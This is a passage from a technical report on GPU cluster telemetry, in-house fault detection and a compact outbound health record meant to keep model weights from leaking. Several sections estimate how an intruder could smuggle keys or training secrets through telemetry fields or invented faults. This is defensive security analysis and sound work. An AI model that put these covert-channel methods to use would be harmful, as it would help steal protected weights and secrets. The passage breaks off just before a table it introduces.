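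**Profiles** are timelines of every function and GPU calculation within a training step. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, generates 63.56 MB per GPU per step, and the profiler in the PyTorch training software generates 48.76 MB. With Nsight Systems, one step on 10,000 GPUs produces over 600 GB, so engineers profile briefly and analyze the results afterwards. *EROICA* (2025) gives a higher figure of 100 MB per second per GPU, which includes hardware measurements taken 10,000 times a second. ARGUS records 10.6 MB per GPU per step and reduces this to 18.7 KB for its database, mainly by grouping similar calculations. The summaries from 10,000 GPUs still total 2.7 GB per minute, nearly nine times the volume of Lablup's metrics from the scaled-up cluster of 100,000 (author's arithmetic).

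**Training metrics** describe the model rather than the hardware, but engineers need them to find silent data corruption and slow nodes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that a job on 4,096 GPUs generated nearly 6 million metric messages per training step, about 1,460 per GPU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on about 6,000 GPUs where combining such metrics across the cluster took around 15 seconds per measured step, so the engineers did it only once every 100 steps. They replaced the usual arrangement, in which an outside service receives everything, with an in-house system that cut the delay to about one second. A few core metrics, such as the model's loss, still go to the outside provider by default. A site that keeps most of its data in-house for security is therefore using an arrangement that at least one other lab chose because of data volume.

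**Crash dumps** are copies of a machine's memory at the moment it failed. Their size depends on which parts of memory the operator chooses to save, up to the total installed memory. One of Lablup's nodes has 2 TiB of main memory and another 1.5 TB on its GPUs. The contents of a dump are a bigger problem than its size, because GPU memory holds the model's parameters during training and a full dump would contain part of the weights that the boundary protects. The outbound telemetry budget should therefore never include dumps.

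### Measuring one's own cluster

Published figures differ too much between clusters to replace a measurement. An operator can make one in five steps.

1. Count the time series. For each scrape, Prometheus automatically records how many samples it received. Adding these up across all exporters and dividing by the interval gives the samples per second. A site that already uses a cloud service may find the number on its bill, since Google charges by the number of samples.
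2. Measure the bytes in each format, both on the network between the exporters and the server and as the daily growth of the database on disk. If the site is considering an outbound feed, it should encode a day's data in that feed's format and measure the result as well.
3. Record at least a week that includes a failure and a restart, when logs are likely to be busiest. Lablup's 21 failures in 55 days amount to two or three per week, so a cluster of that size will usually supply one. On a smaller or quieter cluster, the operators can switch off a node on purpose.
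4. Report the mean and the peak separately for metrics, logs, traces and profiles, and state the length of time over which the peak was averaged. A peak over one second can be much higher than a peak over one hour.
5. List the largest contributors, by exporter and by metric name.

The fourth step is necessary because only some streams are steady. Adamson and colleagues recorded both values at Oak Ridge in May 2023 for Summit and its successor, Frontier. The author calculated the ratios.

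| Stream | Mean, MiB/s | Peak, MiB/s | Peak ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier hardware telemetry | 5.96 | 6.04 | 1.01 |
| Frontier management log | 3.68 | 6.75 | 1.8 |
| Frontier file-system traces | 43 | 85.9 | 2.0 |
| Summit system log | 0.92 | 3.07 | 3.3 |

Frontier's sensors report at a nearly constant rate, as the formula predicts. Its file system sends data in bursts every few minutes, and the volume of Summit's log more than tripled at its peak. A link sized for the average would carry the sensor readings but fall behind on the logs, perhaps during a failure, when engineers most want to read them.

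The largest sources of telemetry may not be the ones an engineer expects. At Oak Ridge, seven of about 220 streams accounted for most of the data. Shin, Osborne and colleagues put the storage system at 3.3 TB per day out of a total of 4.2 to 4.5 TB, compared with 537 GB for the power and temperature of the compute nodes and 32 GB for the network between them. Trimming GPU metrics there would have barely changed the total.

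The report should also specify exactly what was counted. Adamson and colleagues give Oak Ridge's output as about 1.3 TB per day, but also report an average write rate of 72 MB/s, which comes to 6.2 TB per day (author's arithmetic). The figures may date from different months or cover different streams. Anyone sizing a link from the paper would have to guess which figure to use, and a wrong guess would put the estimate off by a factor of nearly five.

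### A day of telemetry compared with the weights

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1 to 2 TB, at one or two bytes per parameter. The 455 GB of metrics that a 100,000-GPU cluster would produce in a day is between a quarter and a half of that. With communication traces included, a day of unreduced telemetry would be well above the size of the weights. A link with just enough bandwidth for the metrics could send out a one-terabyte model in a little over two days.

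The comparison is less alarming for a small cluster. Lablup's GPUs produced 2.3 GB of metrics per day while training a model of 102 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 204 GB, so a day's metrics came to just over 1% of its size. Compression would also help on a large cluster. If Lablup's data takes 16 bytes per sample and compresses as well as Summit's live stream did, the 455 GB per day would shrink to about 62 GB, or 6 Mbit/s (author's arithmetic). That is still a lot of data for a link meant to report hardware health.

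Oak Ridge's engineers need much less than that once the data has been processed. Shin, Osborne and colleagues classify the data by how heavily it has been processed, and the most refined class, which includes the data prepared for charts and analysis, comes to about 10 MB per day. That averages less than 1 kbit/s (author's arithmetic).

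## Detecting and handling faults inside the boundary

Software inside the boundary can detect a fault and restart the affected job without sending any data out. Monitoring programs collect readings and error codes from every node, and detection software uses them to identify a suspect node. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to nodes, cordons that node so that no new job uses it. The training job restarts from its last checkpoint, with a spare node replacing the suspect one. Tests then show whether the suspect node is broken, and if it is, a technician on site repairs or replaces it.

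NVIDIA's open-source program NVSentinel automates most of this on clusters that run Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many servers. According to the *NVSentinel Overview*, it monitors GPU health and system logs, cordons faulty nodes, drains them (clears them of running work) and starts repairs without human intervention. It runs on about 40,000 GPUs and processes tens of millions of health events a month, or more than eight per GPU per day (author's arithmetic). Staff couldn't read that many events, so a large site needs this kind of automation whether or not it restricts outbound data. Cautious operators can start with monitoring alone, or add cordoning and draining without automatic repairs.

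The automated steps are fast. *GPU Fault Detection with NVSentinel on Azure AKS*, by jingchaozhang, describes a test on a cloud cluster in which the node was cordoned about 20 seconds after a GPU fault was injected. This was one engineer's test of a fault that NVIDIA's tools recognize immediately. Faults without an error code take longer to find, and the job still needs a healthy node after the cordon.

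### Acting on an error code

When a GPU reports an XID code, the software can look up how to respond. In a sample rule from NVIDIA, NVSentinel cordons any node that reports an XID error marked as fatal. The first three rows below follow Lablup's classification, and the rest come from NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage*, a guide for support teams.

| XID code | What happens to the node | What happens to the work on it |
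|---|---|---|
| 31, 43, 94 | Stays in service | Job restarts from its checkpoint |
| 119, 145, 149 | Cordon, then GPU reset | Job moves to a spare node |
| 79 | Cordon, then reboot | Job moves to a spare node |
| 48 followed by 63 or 64 | Cordon, then GPU reset | Remaining work finishes before the reset |
| 95 | Immediate reboot, unless several users share the GPU | All work on the node stops |
| 45 | Nothing | Nothing; another fault caused the code |

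Sources disagree on some of the codes in the table. NVIDIA's guide treats code 31 as suspected hardware trouble and refers operators to the vendor, whereas Lablup just restarts the job. A sensible local rule would be to restart the job the first time and test the node if the code recurs there. Advice on code 79 is also divided, but once the job has moved to a spare node, there is little downside to trying a reboot first. Code 94 also requires a later reset, because the GPU switches to its replacement memory row only then.

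For some errors, the GPU itself reports which action to take. NVIDIA's *Error Recovery and Response Flags* describes a flag that uncorrectable errors trigger, with values for no action, a GPU reset or a node reboot. Another value means the operator should stop all direct traffic between GPUs and then read the flag again. A further value marks a GPU that has lost part of its capacity and can finish its current work but should get no more before a reset. A site that uses these flags depends less on keeping its own table current.

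Many jobs fail because of their own software, and the job's text output usually shows why. Agarwal and Ekbal built GPUAlert for clusters with restricted outbound connections. It checks the output against 15 text patterns, starting with the most specific, and bases its diagnosis on the first match. On 12 kinds of failure that they reproduced on a real GPU, it scored 0.997 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong diagnoses. Using only the program's exit code scored 0.133 on the full set of 15 kinds of failure. They tested only on a single older GPU, so the results provide little evidence about failures in communication between nodes.

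GPUAlert emails its diagnosis with the logs attached, along with output files of up to 25 MB each. The mail server and every recipient therefore have to be inside the boundary.

### Comparing each node with its peers

About half of failures produce no XID code, and fixed alarm limits are a poor way to catch them because normal readings depend on the job. Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Minder*, give the example of a GPU at 70°C, which is normal at a clock frequency of 1,800 MHz but abnormal at 1,350 MHz. Nodes on the same training job do nearly the same work at the same time, so the other nodes show what is normal. A simple version of the comparison has five steps:

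1. Take one metric from every node on the job over the same short period, and find the median, the middle value when the readings are sorted.
2. Calculate how far each node's reading is from the median, ignoring whether it is above or below.
3. Find the median of those distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation (MAD). It is the typical distance.
4. Divide each node's distance by the MAD to get its score.
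5. Raise an alarm only if the same node's score stays above a threshold for several periods in a row.

As a formula, with xᵢ as the reading from node i:

**scoreᵢ = |xᵢ − median(x)| ÷ MAD, where MAD = median of |xⱼ − median(x)| over all nodes j**

The readings in this example are invented. They are the average GPU power draw on seven nodes over one minute, with a median of 691 watts and a MAD of 3 watts.

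| Node | Power draw (W) | Distance from median (W) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 690 | 1 | 0.3 |
| B | 694 | 3 | 1.0 |
| C | 687 | 4 | 1.3 |
| D | 692 | 1 | 0.3 |
| E | 612 | 79 | 26.3 |
| F | 695 | 4 | 1.3 |
| G | 691 | 0 | 0.0 |

Node E draws 11% less power than the median, about the same deficit as Amazon's nodes with faulty power delivery. It is the only outlier at a threshold of 5.

The more familiar method measures distance from the mean in standard deviations, and it would probably miss node E. The bad reading pulls the mean down to 680 watts and increases the standard deviation to 30, so node E scores only 2.26. With seven nodes, no reading can score above 2.27, however extreme, so a typical threshold of 3 would never trigger (author's arithmetic). The median and the MAD barely change when one reading is far off.

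The alarm has to wait for several periods because sensors glitch and nodes pause briefly. Suppose node C scores 14 in the next minute and 1 in the minute after, while node E stays above 20 for four minutes. Software that requires four consecutive minutes of high scores raises an alarm for E and ignores C.

Error counters are usually zero on most nodes, so their MAD is also zero and calculating the score would mean dividing by zero. For these metrics, the software can set a minimum MAD or use a fixed limit instead.

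Peer comparison fails when all the nodes drift together. If the cooling water warms up or a driver update slows every GPU, the median moves with the readings and every score stays low. The software also needs absolute limits and a record of how fast the job used to run. NVIDIA recommends measuring network performance before a cluster enters service, so that engineers have a baseline.

Comparing each node with the median also fails when nodes have different roles. On Lablup's cluster, 48 of the 60 training nodes wrote about 26 GB each at every checkpoint, and the other 12 wrote about 2 GB each. The median would be about 26 GB, so 12 healthy nodes would look broken at every save. The software has to compare nodes only with others in the same role, which requires information from the training program about how it divided the work.

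Several nodes can fail at once. At ByteDance, a switch reboot takes 32 of about 600 machines offline, and Deng and colleagues found that their detection system could hardly identify them because the disruption spreads to other machines within milliseconds, while the readings are a second apart. Such cases made up less than 1% of the total, and the switch's own monitoring alerts engineers to them.

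To catch silent data corruption, *SCOUT* (2026) compares peers' calculations instead of their hardware readings. It gives equivalent workers the same inputs and random numbers, then compares short numerical signatures of their results. If a strict majority of the signatures match, a worker with a different signature is the suspect.

### Minder

ByteDance had used Minder on all its distributed training jobs for over a year when Deng and colleagues described it. About every eight minutes, Minder fetches the last 15 minutes of each job's readings from an internal database. It examines one metric at a time, starting with those that best reveal faults. A small neural network trained on past readings first removes noise. Minder then adds up how far each machine's readings are from those of every other machine. The machine with the highest total becomes a suspect if that total exceeds a threshold,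 and Minder raises an alarm if the same machine remains the suspect for four minutes.

The metric that best reveals a fault may come from a different component. When a GPU memory error stops the training process on one machine, that machine's CPU usage falls, while the other machines stay busy waiting for it. CPU usage revealed 80% of memory errors, and GPU metrics revealed 66%. A degraded PCIe connection showed up in GPU metrics in only 8% of cases, but it always showed up in the count of pause requests, which a network card sends when its buffer is full.

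Deng and colleagues tested Minder on 150 real faults, using the first three months of data for training. About 90% of its alarms were correct, and it detected 88% of the faults. For a standard statistical method with no neural network, the figures were 79% and 77%. A site could therefore start with simple peer comparison, which needs no training data, and expect to miss more faults until it has enough readings to train a better detector.

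The average reaction time of 3.6 seconds reported in the paper covers a single check. With the four minutes of persistence and up to eight minutes between checks, an alarm could take about 12 minutes (author's arithmetic). This is still much faster than searching by hand, which took ByteDance's engineers over half an hour on average and sometimes days.

Minder identifies the faulty machine but not the cause of the fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) defends isolating machines before finding the cause, because GPU time is so expensive that quickly removing a whole suspect group often costs less than searching for the exact faulty part. Its system pauses the job for tests only when a crash or an invalid training result has no clear source. This approach suits a site that restricts outbound data, because diagnosis that needs outside experts can wait until the job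 is running again.

### Restarting on a spare node

Restarting a large job is harder to automate than finding the broken node. Lablup's scheduler starts a 60-node job only when all 60 nodes are available, because a partial start would leave the nodes waiting for each other forever. After a failure, Lablup's software waited about ten minutes and tried again. Over 73 days, the operators' logs recorded 12 chains of these automatic retries, totaling 73 attempts.

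| | Automatic retries | Manual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33.3% (4 of 12 chains) | 12.5% (13 of 104 sessions) |
| Median downtime | 1.9 hours (4 recoveries) | 3.3 hours (17 recoveries) |
| Median gap before the next attempt | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Longest gap before the next attempt | Not given; half were 10–11 minutes | 430 minutes |

The success rates are not directly comparable, because a chain contains about six attempts and a manual session only one. If each successful chain had one successful retry, only 4 of the 61 retries worked, or 6.6%. Without one chain that failed 30 times in a row, the figure is 13%, almost the same as for manual sessions (author's arithmetic). Each automatic attempt was therefore no more likely to succeed than a manual one. The advantage of automation was that it kept trying at night and on weekends. People usually restarted the job faster,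 but one manual recovery took 53 hours.

The downtime comparison is also weak because it includes only four automatic recoveries, and Lablup mentions automatic episodes of 3.25 and 9.65 hours. A few more cases could easily change the median.

Those long episodes happened because nobody renewed the GPU software licenses after technicians replaced hardware, so the repaired nodes could not rejoin the cluster. Fewer than 60 nodes were available, and every retry failed for hours. Lablup solved this by switching to floating licenses, which aren't tied to particular machines. A site behind a boundary must also make sure that no license requires contact with an outside server.

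Spare nodes also ran short because of how operators handled suspect machines. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large jobs. Operators mostly excluded them on purpose, by running small jobs on them to keep them out of the 60-node job. The cluster had only three spares, so excluding three nodes left none.

Most failed chains had software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix. They took about 35 hours, or 2.7% of total training time. Lablup calls these GPU-hours, but the percentage is consistent only with wall-clock hours, which would mean about 17,000 GPU-hours on 60 nodes (author's arithmetic). Lablup proposes doubling the wait after each failure, from 10 to 20 to 40 minutes, and using the XID code to decide whether to retry immediately, reset the GPU first, or stop and notify the operators.

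Even a successful restart takes time. The job loses the work it has done since the last checkpoint, which averaged 0.98 hours across 23 abnormal endings, and loading the saved state took a median of 31 minutes. More frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work. A standard formula gives the best interval between checkpoints as √(2δM), where δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. For most of Lablup's run, a save took an estimated 18 seconds and failures were 56.2 hours apart, so the best interval was 45 minutes, but the actual interval was 133 minutes. The shorter interval would have reduced the share of training time taken up by saves and lost work from 2.2% to about 1.3% (author's arithmetic).

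### Testing the suspect node

The cordoned node may be healthy, so it needs a test before anybody replaces parts. NVIDIA's DCGM, which also supplies the GPU readings, includes a stress test that takes about 30 minutes. To find network faults, NVIDIA suggests measuring communication between pairs of nodes. If one pair is slow, engineers retest each of its nodes with a different partner, and the pair that includes the faulty node will be slow again.

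Amazon's system, Guard, relies heavily on such tests. During training, it flags a node only when several signals differ from those of its peers over consecutive periods. If the job hasn't slowed down, Guard keeps the node in the job and monitors it more closely. A node that leaves the job goes through a one-to-two-hour test, which Liu and colleagues call a node sweep. The sweep measures the sustained computing speed of each GPU and the bandwidth between every pair of GPUs in the node. It then runs a small training task on two nodes to expose slow network links. Running the task on four or eight nodes exposed little more.

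A node that passes the long tests returns to service, and one that fails stays out for repair. Staff replace any node that enters this process three times within a week. The long tests find faulty nodes that pass ordinary checks, which typically last only seconds.

Liu and colleagues compared four setups on jobs with thousands of GPUs. Utilization here is the share of the GPUs' theoretical computing power used for the model's calculations.

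| Setup | Average time to failure | Human intervention | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests only | 6.6 hours | 5.6 hours | 5% |
| With node sweep | 8.1 hours | 2.0 hours | 10% |
| With node sweep and monitoring during training | 9.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 14% |
| With monitoring and an enhanced node sweep | 16.7 hours | 0.5 hours | 17% |

The average training step also shortened from 17 seconds to 10, and the variation between runs fell from 20% to 1%. Most of the improvement in time to failure came from the enhanced sweep. The results come from production jobs over several months, so other changes may have contributed. Utilization also started very low, at 5%, so a cluster that already runs well has much less to gain.

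These tests are essential because Guard raises many false alarms. It wrongly flags 12.4% of healthy nodes and misses 7.8% of slow ones. In a cluster of 1,000 nodes, 10 of them slow, one pass would flag about 9 slow nodes and 123 healthy ones, so 93% of the flagged nodes would be healthy (author's arithmetic). Without a local test to clear the healthy nodes, the cluster would run out of spares almost immediately.

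A technician takes over when software can't fix the node. Some faults need only simple work on site, such as reseating a connector to fix certain NVLink errors. If the GPU has failed, the manufacturer usually requires results from its field diagnostic program before it accepts a return. This is the first step in the loop where someone outside may need data from the cluster.

### What local handling costs

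Computers are the smallest expense. Deng and colleagues monitored all of the company's training jobs by running Minder on one dedicated machine with 512 GB of memory and 1.6 TB of disk. At Lablup's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 41 TB of metrics in 90 days, before compression (author's arithmetic). A few storage servers can hold that, though a site should keep at least two copies.

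The number of spare nodes a cluster needs depends on how long repairs take. On average, the number out of service equals the number that fail each day multiplied by the days each repair takes. At Meta's recent rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 12,500 nodes would lose up to 29 a day. If each repair took two days, about 58 nodes would be out at any time, or 0.5% of the cluster. If replacement parts or a cleared specialist took two weeks to arrive, about 400 would be out, or 3.2% (author's arithmetic, on assumed repair times). These are upper estimates because many interruptions don't remove a node. Still, if the boundary slows repairs, it could greatly increase spending on spares, so keeping parts on site may be worth more than better detection software.

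Staff are probably the hardest part to provide. Lablup's longest manual recoveries happened when failures came at night or on weekends. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five full-time employees once holidays and sickness are included (author's arithmetic). At a high-security site, each of them needs clearance to enter. The position also costs as much to staff for a small cluster as for a large one.

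Detection software also needs updates from outside. As NVIDIA describes it, NVSentinel's standard installation downloads the program from a public online registry, which an isolated site can't reach. The site has to bring in each version, inspect it and serve it from an internal registry. It must update the XID rules together with the GPU driver, because NVIDIA's codes for NVLink errors depend on the driver, and with outdated rules the software may misread them and choose the wrong repair.

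## Designing the summary that is allowed to leave

People outside the boundary still decide when to send staff, which parts to ship and how many nodes to buy, and the summary record has to support those decisions. They don't need temperature readings to repair GPUs once software and technicians inside handle the faults. It is safer to start with an empty record and add a field only if a particular reader would act differently because of it. A designer who starts with the available metrics and deletes some will probably still send too much. The table applies this rule to five likely readers (the entries are the author's judgement).

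| Outside reader | Decision | Coarsest data that supports it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations desk | Whether to call in more people | Nodes out of service, by type of fault | Every minute |
| Power and cooling staff | Whether to adjust the water supply | Number of GPUs in each temperature band | Every minute |
| Spare-parts logistics | Which parts to ship | Failed parts by type, and stock left on site | Daily |
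| Capacity planners | How many nodes to order | Average share of nodes in service | Weekly |
| Management | Whether a training run will finish on time | Progress as a percentage of the plan | Weekly |

None of these readers needs to know which node failed. The technician does, but the technician is inside.

A health summary can be as small as two bits, which is enough to choose among four messages. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) described a plan for Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998, to assess its own health and transmit one of four messages, each on its own radio frequency. According to JPL's *Beacon monitor operations*, the choice of message indicates how urgently the craft needs contact with the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network. Two bits can't identify which replacement part to ship, so a data center needs a somewhat larger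 record, but it can also use a short list of messages agreed in advance.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* proposes a less strict version for computers in orbit. The computers would keep raw readings on board for a limited time and send down health summaries, with excerpts of the readings when something happens. A site guarding model weights should leave out the excerpts, because they contain raw values that an intruder may have chosen and their length depends on events in the cluster.

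### What each reduction can hide

**Longer intervals.** Less frequent reports hide short events. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that operated Summit, observed power swings of up to 7 megawatts in less than a minute during some jobs. A one-minute average would flatten any swing that rose and fell within the minute. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a two-node test in which network traffic from training should have appeared as spikes near the link's full speed. With samples 15 seconds apart, the graph showed a flat line at about 2 GB/s. A link that kept stalling and catching up could have had the same average.

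**Window statistics.** Shin and colleagues reduced Summit's one-second readings to ten-second windows and kept the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each. If a GPU running at 1.93 GHz overheats and drops to 1.38 GHz for six seconds of a one-minute window, the mean falls by only 3%, which is easy to overlook, but the minimum is 1.38 GHz (author's arithmetic). These statistics discard the order of the readings, so one six-second drop and six separate one-second drops produce identical numbers. Short windows also reduce the data only modestly, since ten readings become four statistics.

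**Counts and distributions.** Summit's facility engineers compared the temperature and flow of the cooling water with a histogram of the temperatures of every GPU and main processor. A histogram shows general warming clearly but can hide one hot GPU among thousands. Counting faults by rack narrows the location of a fault to one rack, which on Summit holds 18 nodes. However, the count doesn't change if one node in a rack fails in the same minute that another returns from repair.

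The t-digest, which stores approximate percentiles, is a more precise alternative to the histogram. It is especially accurate at the extremes, where faults tend to appear, and software can merge digests from different machines. *Do Data Center Network Metrics Predict Application-Facing Performance?* (2024) describes its use on billions of daily messages between programs. The t-digest suits analysis inside the boundary better than the outbound record, because its values can be almost anything, which gives an intruder more room to hide data than a histogram does. A simple program can check that a histogram's counts are whole numbers that add up to the number of GPUs.

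The management controllers on Summit's nodes sent a reading only when its value changed. This saves a lot of data on a healthy cluster, but the receiver can't tell a dead sensor from a steady temperature, because neither sends anything. If the receiver misses a message, its information about that node stays wrong until the next change. The volume also rises during a failure, which would conflict with sending data at a fixed rate. The record should therefore include every node's status each time, even if it hasn't changed.

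**Rounding** a temperature to one of four bands limits that field to at most 2 bits, compared with about 10 bits in the decimals of a single power reading. But rounding also hides slow drift within a band. The GPU at Lablup that accumulated 254 corrected memory remappings would have looked healthy for weeks in a record that showed only uncorrectable errors. Software inside the cluster therefore has to watch the exact counter and change the node's status code when the count climbs too fast.

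Replacing error messages with fixed codes from a short list removes free text, the easiest place to hide data. It also hides any fault that the list's designers didn't foresee, so the list needs an "other" code. If that code becomes common, engineers inside should investigate and propose a new entry. The software outside needs the same update, or it will misread the new code.

### Four bytes per node

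An example record for 12,500 nodes uses four bytes per node every minute. The designer sets the order of the nodes in advance, so the first four bytes always belong to the first node and the record needs no names or addresses.

| Byte | Allowed values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| State | In service; under watch; cordoned; in testing; awaiting repair; in repair; spare; not reporting | 8 |
| Fault class | None; GPU memory; GPU off the bus; NVLink; network; cooling; power; storage; slow without known cause; suspected data corruption; software; other | 12 |
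| Temperature band | In line with peers; hotter than peers; hot enough to throttle; no reading | 4 |
| Speed relative to peers | Normal or idle; 10–20% slower; over 20% slower; out of service | 4 |

The speed bands use the thresholds at which Amazon's system replaces a node at the next checkpoint or immediately.

The record takes up 50,000 bytes a minute, or about 6.7 kbit/s, not counting the addresses and checksums that the network adds (framing). That is 72 MB a day, about 1/6,300 of the 455 GB of raw metrics estimated for the same cluster (author's arithmetic).

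This design includes more than the five outside readers need, since they could manage without data on individual nodes. That data lets an outside engineer notice when failures cluster in one part of the building or when the same node keeps failing. Most of the summary is repetition. At Meta's recent rate, 12,500 nodes would have up to 29 interruptions a day. Identifying the node, fault class and minute takes about 29 bits per interruption, so a day's new faults would fit in roughly 105 bytes (author's arithmetic).

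If 6.7 kbit/s is too much for a site, it could send only a list of the newest faults. A list of 32 four-byte entries would need 17 bit/s (author's arithmetic). A single switch taking 32 machines offline, as happens at ByteDance, would fill the list, so it would also need a "list full" code and a total count.

### Building and checking the record

A separate machine inside the boundary, never the node itself, should compute each node's four bytes. It should take each field from the source that an intruder on the node would find hardest to falsify. The scheduler records whether a node is cordoned, and the other nodes' timings show whether it is slow. Its temperature can come from the baseboard management controller, which runs on a separate processor. The fault class is the easiest field to falsify because it often depends on the node's own log.

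The machine should be simple enough for one person to read all of its code. Programs that interpret logs or run neural networks belong on other computers, which pass on their results as numbers. Before releasing a record, the machine makes four checks:

1. The record is exactly 50,000 bytes long.
2. Every byte has one of the values allowed for its field.
3. The four values for a node are compatible. A node that isn't reporting can't have a speed, for instance.
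4. The change since the last record is possible. A node can't go from awaiting repair to in service without a test.

If an entry fails, the machine replaces it with the "not reporting" code and raises an internal alarm. Deleting the entry instead would shift every later node to the wrong position.

In the SL5 draft, the base text of the control against exfiltration recommends devices that strictly enforce a format. Thiergart and colleagues treat such measures as additions to the hardware cap.

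The checks reduce how much an intruder can send. Four unrestricted bytes carry 32 bits, but the table allows only 1,536 combinations, or about 10.6 bits, and the rules on compatible values reduce that further. However, format checks can't detect a false value that fits the format. An intruder on one node who chose between two temperature bands each minute would leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four hours. If the machine changed a band only after four minutes of consistent readings, the leak would take 17 hours (author's arithmetic). The intruder could also do this with true readings, by giving the GPU more work to make it hotter.

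Alarms for unusual behavior help only against clumsy attempts. At Meta's rate, a server causes an interruption about once every 14 months, so one that changes bands all night is suspicious. But an intruder who controls many nodes can spread the changes across them. Each invented fault conveys about 17 bits by naming one of 12,500 nodes and one of 11 fault classes, so 15 faults are enough to send the key (author's arithmetic). On a cluster with up to 29 real interruptions a day, 15 more might not look unusual.

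### What the record gives away

Training methods are another secret small enough to fit under the egress limit. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and that a thief who obtained the methods could save years of research. A page describing one method is about 3,000 bytes, which an intruder could send out by reporting some 1,400 invented faults, or 15 a day for three months (author's arithmetic).

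For such secrets, RAND mainly recommends compartmentalization, which gives each person and system only the information it needs. For telemetry, this would mean splitting the record after it leaves, so that the parts warehouse receives its daily counts but not the status of individual nodes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also accept that an organization may protect its weights more strictly than its methods. A site that does so can be less strict about the rest of this problem.

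Truthful telemetry can also reveal what a cluster is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine ordinary GPU measurements, including power draw, temperature, utilization and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used a GPU's power and temperature readings to extract details of the model it was running. They took readings seven times a second for two minutes while the GPU ran transformers, the type of model behind most current language systems. Their software identified the model's family with over 89% accuracy on average, and the number of layers and attention heads (parallel parts within a layer) with 100% accuracy. The test was easier than spying on a frontier lab,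 because the software chose among known configurations of fairly small models on a single GPU. Still, NVIDIA responded by advising operators to turn off telemetry for more security-sensitive uses.

Reporting less often doesn't reliably protect against this, although both experiments used readings far more frequent than one a minute. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, traffic between the two nodes averaged about 1 GB/s over five minutes during training and 10 kB/s when the model was answering requests. A 100,000-fold difference would still be visible after almost any averaging or rounding, so the record shouldn't include traffic at all.

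A better solution is to report how each node differs from its peers. When a job starts, power and temperature rise on all of its nodes together, which reveals the job. A fault usually makes one node differ from the others. Reporting only the difference therefore keeps most of the information about the fault and removes most of what would reveal the job. For this reason, the example record has no power or utilization field, and its temperature and speed are relative to other nodes. The throttling band is the exception, because staff need to know if the whole cluster overheats.

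The timing of jobs is harder to hide. If the record showed 100,000 GPUs starting one job together and stopping 90 days later, an outsider could estimate the total computation. Assuming each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁶ operations (author's arithmetic). The example record therefore uses the same codes for busy and idle nodes, and capacity planners have to get utilization from a less frequent report.

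### Metering from outside

Some useful measurements need no data from the nodes. Meters on the building's power supply and cooling water can belong to a separate system with no network path to the enclave. Summit's cooling plant recorded mechanical, electrical and environmental data about every 15 seconds, and the data for all of 2020 took up 256 MB, or 0.7 MB a day (author's arithmetic).

Shin and colleagues compared power readings from Summit's main electrical switchboards with the sum of the readings from its node sensors. The totals differed by 11% on average, but they rose and fell together. An outside meter can therefore confirm a large change in power even if its reading doesn't match the node total. Summit drew 2.5 MW when idle and averaged 5 to 6 MW over the year, so a cluster-wide stop would be obvious at the switchboard.

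A building's power meter can't detect a single broken node. If 100,000 GPUs draw 150 MW, an eight-GPU node accounts for 0.008% of the total (author's arithmetic). The meter is most useful as a check on the record. If the record shows every node in service but building power has fallen by half, somebody should ask the staff inside whether the job has ended or the record is wrong.

More detailed meters bring back the disclosure problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, they separated training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models their software had not seen. Most of the signal from AI work was below 20 kHz. *DiG* (2018) describes small computers that measure each node's power at the plug 50,000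 times a second, fast enough to capture frequencies up to 25 kHz. A node's power supply may smooth out part of the signal, but nobody should assume it removes all of it. Outside meters should therefore average their readings over at least a minute before storing them.

Even a slow meter reveals when large jobs start and stop, so hiding job times in the record achieves little if the same reader can see the building's power. An intruder could also send data by varying the load on the GPUs, and swings of several megawatts are normal on a machine like Summit. The meter readings therefore count as outbound telemetry, even though the meters are outside.

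The management controllers on the nodes don't count as outside meters, even though engineers call their data "out-of-band". The term means only that the readings bypass the node's operating system and the job's network. The controllers are still part of the nodes, and on Summit each collecting server was connected to 288 of them. The controllers and the servers therefore all have a path to machines that can hold weights. The controllers can also have security vulnerabilities, and *DiG* mentions some in IPMI that the newer Redfish interface fixes. So the controllers' network has to end inside the boundary, at the machine that builds the record.

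### Replaying past failures

To decide whether a summary is good enough, operators replay old failures through it. They need the stored readings and, for each failure, the time it began, the node and the cause that engineers eventually found. They feed the readings to the machine that builds the summary, at normal speed or faster, and give only its output to the people or programs that would read it outside. For each failure, they note whether the summary showed the right node and fault class, and how many minutes after the failure began it did so. They also replay several weeks without failures to count false alarms.

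Shin and colleagues combined Summit's readings with its job history and GPU failure log to study reliability. A site without its own history can practice on *Long Term Per-Component Power and Thermal Measurements of the OLCF Summit System*, a public dataset with both ten-second and one-minute averages. Engineers can compare them to see which power and temperature changes disappear in the one-minute averages. They can't use the dataset to test network or storage faults.

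The table gives the author's estimate of what a replay of Lablup's 21 failures might show. It is based on the published descriptions and assumes a detector that, like ByteDance's, can take up to 12 minutes to raise an alarm.

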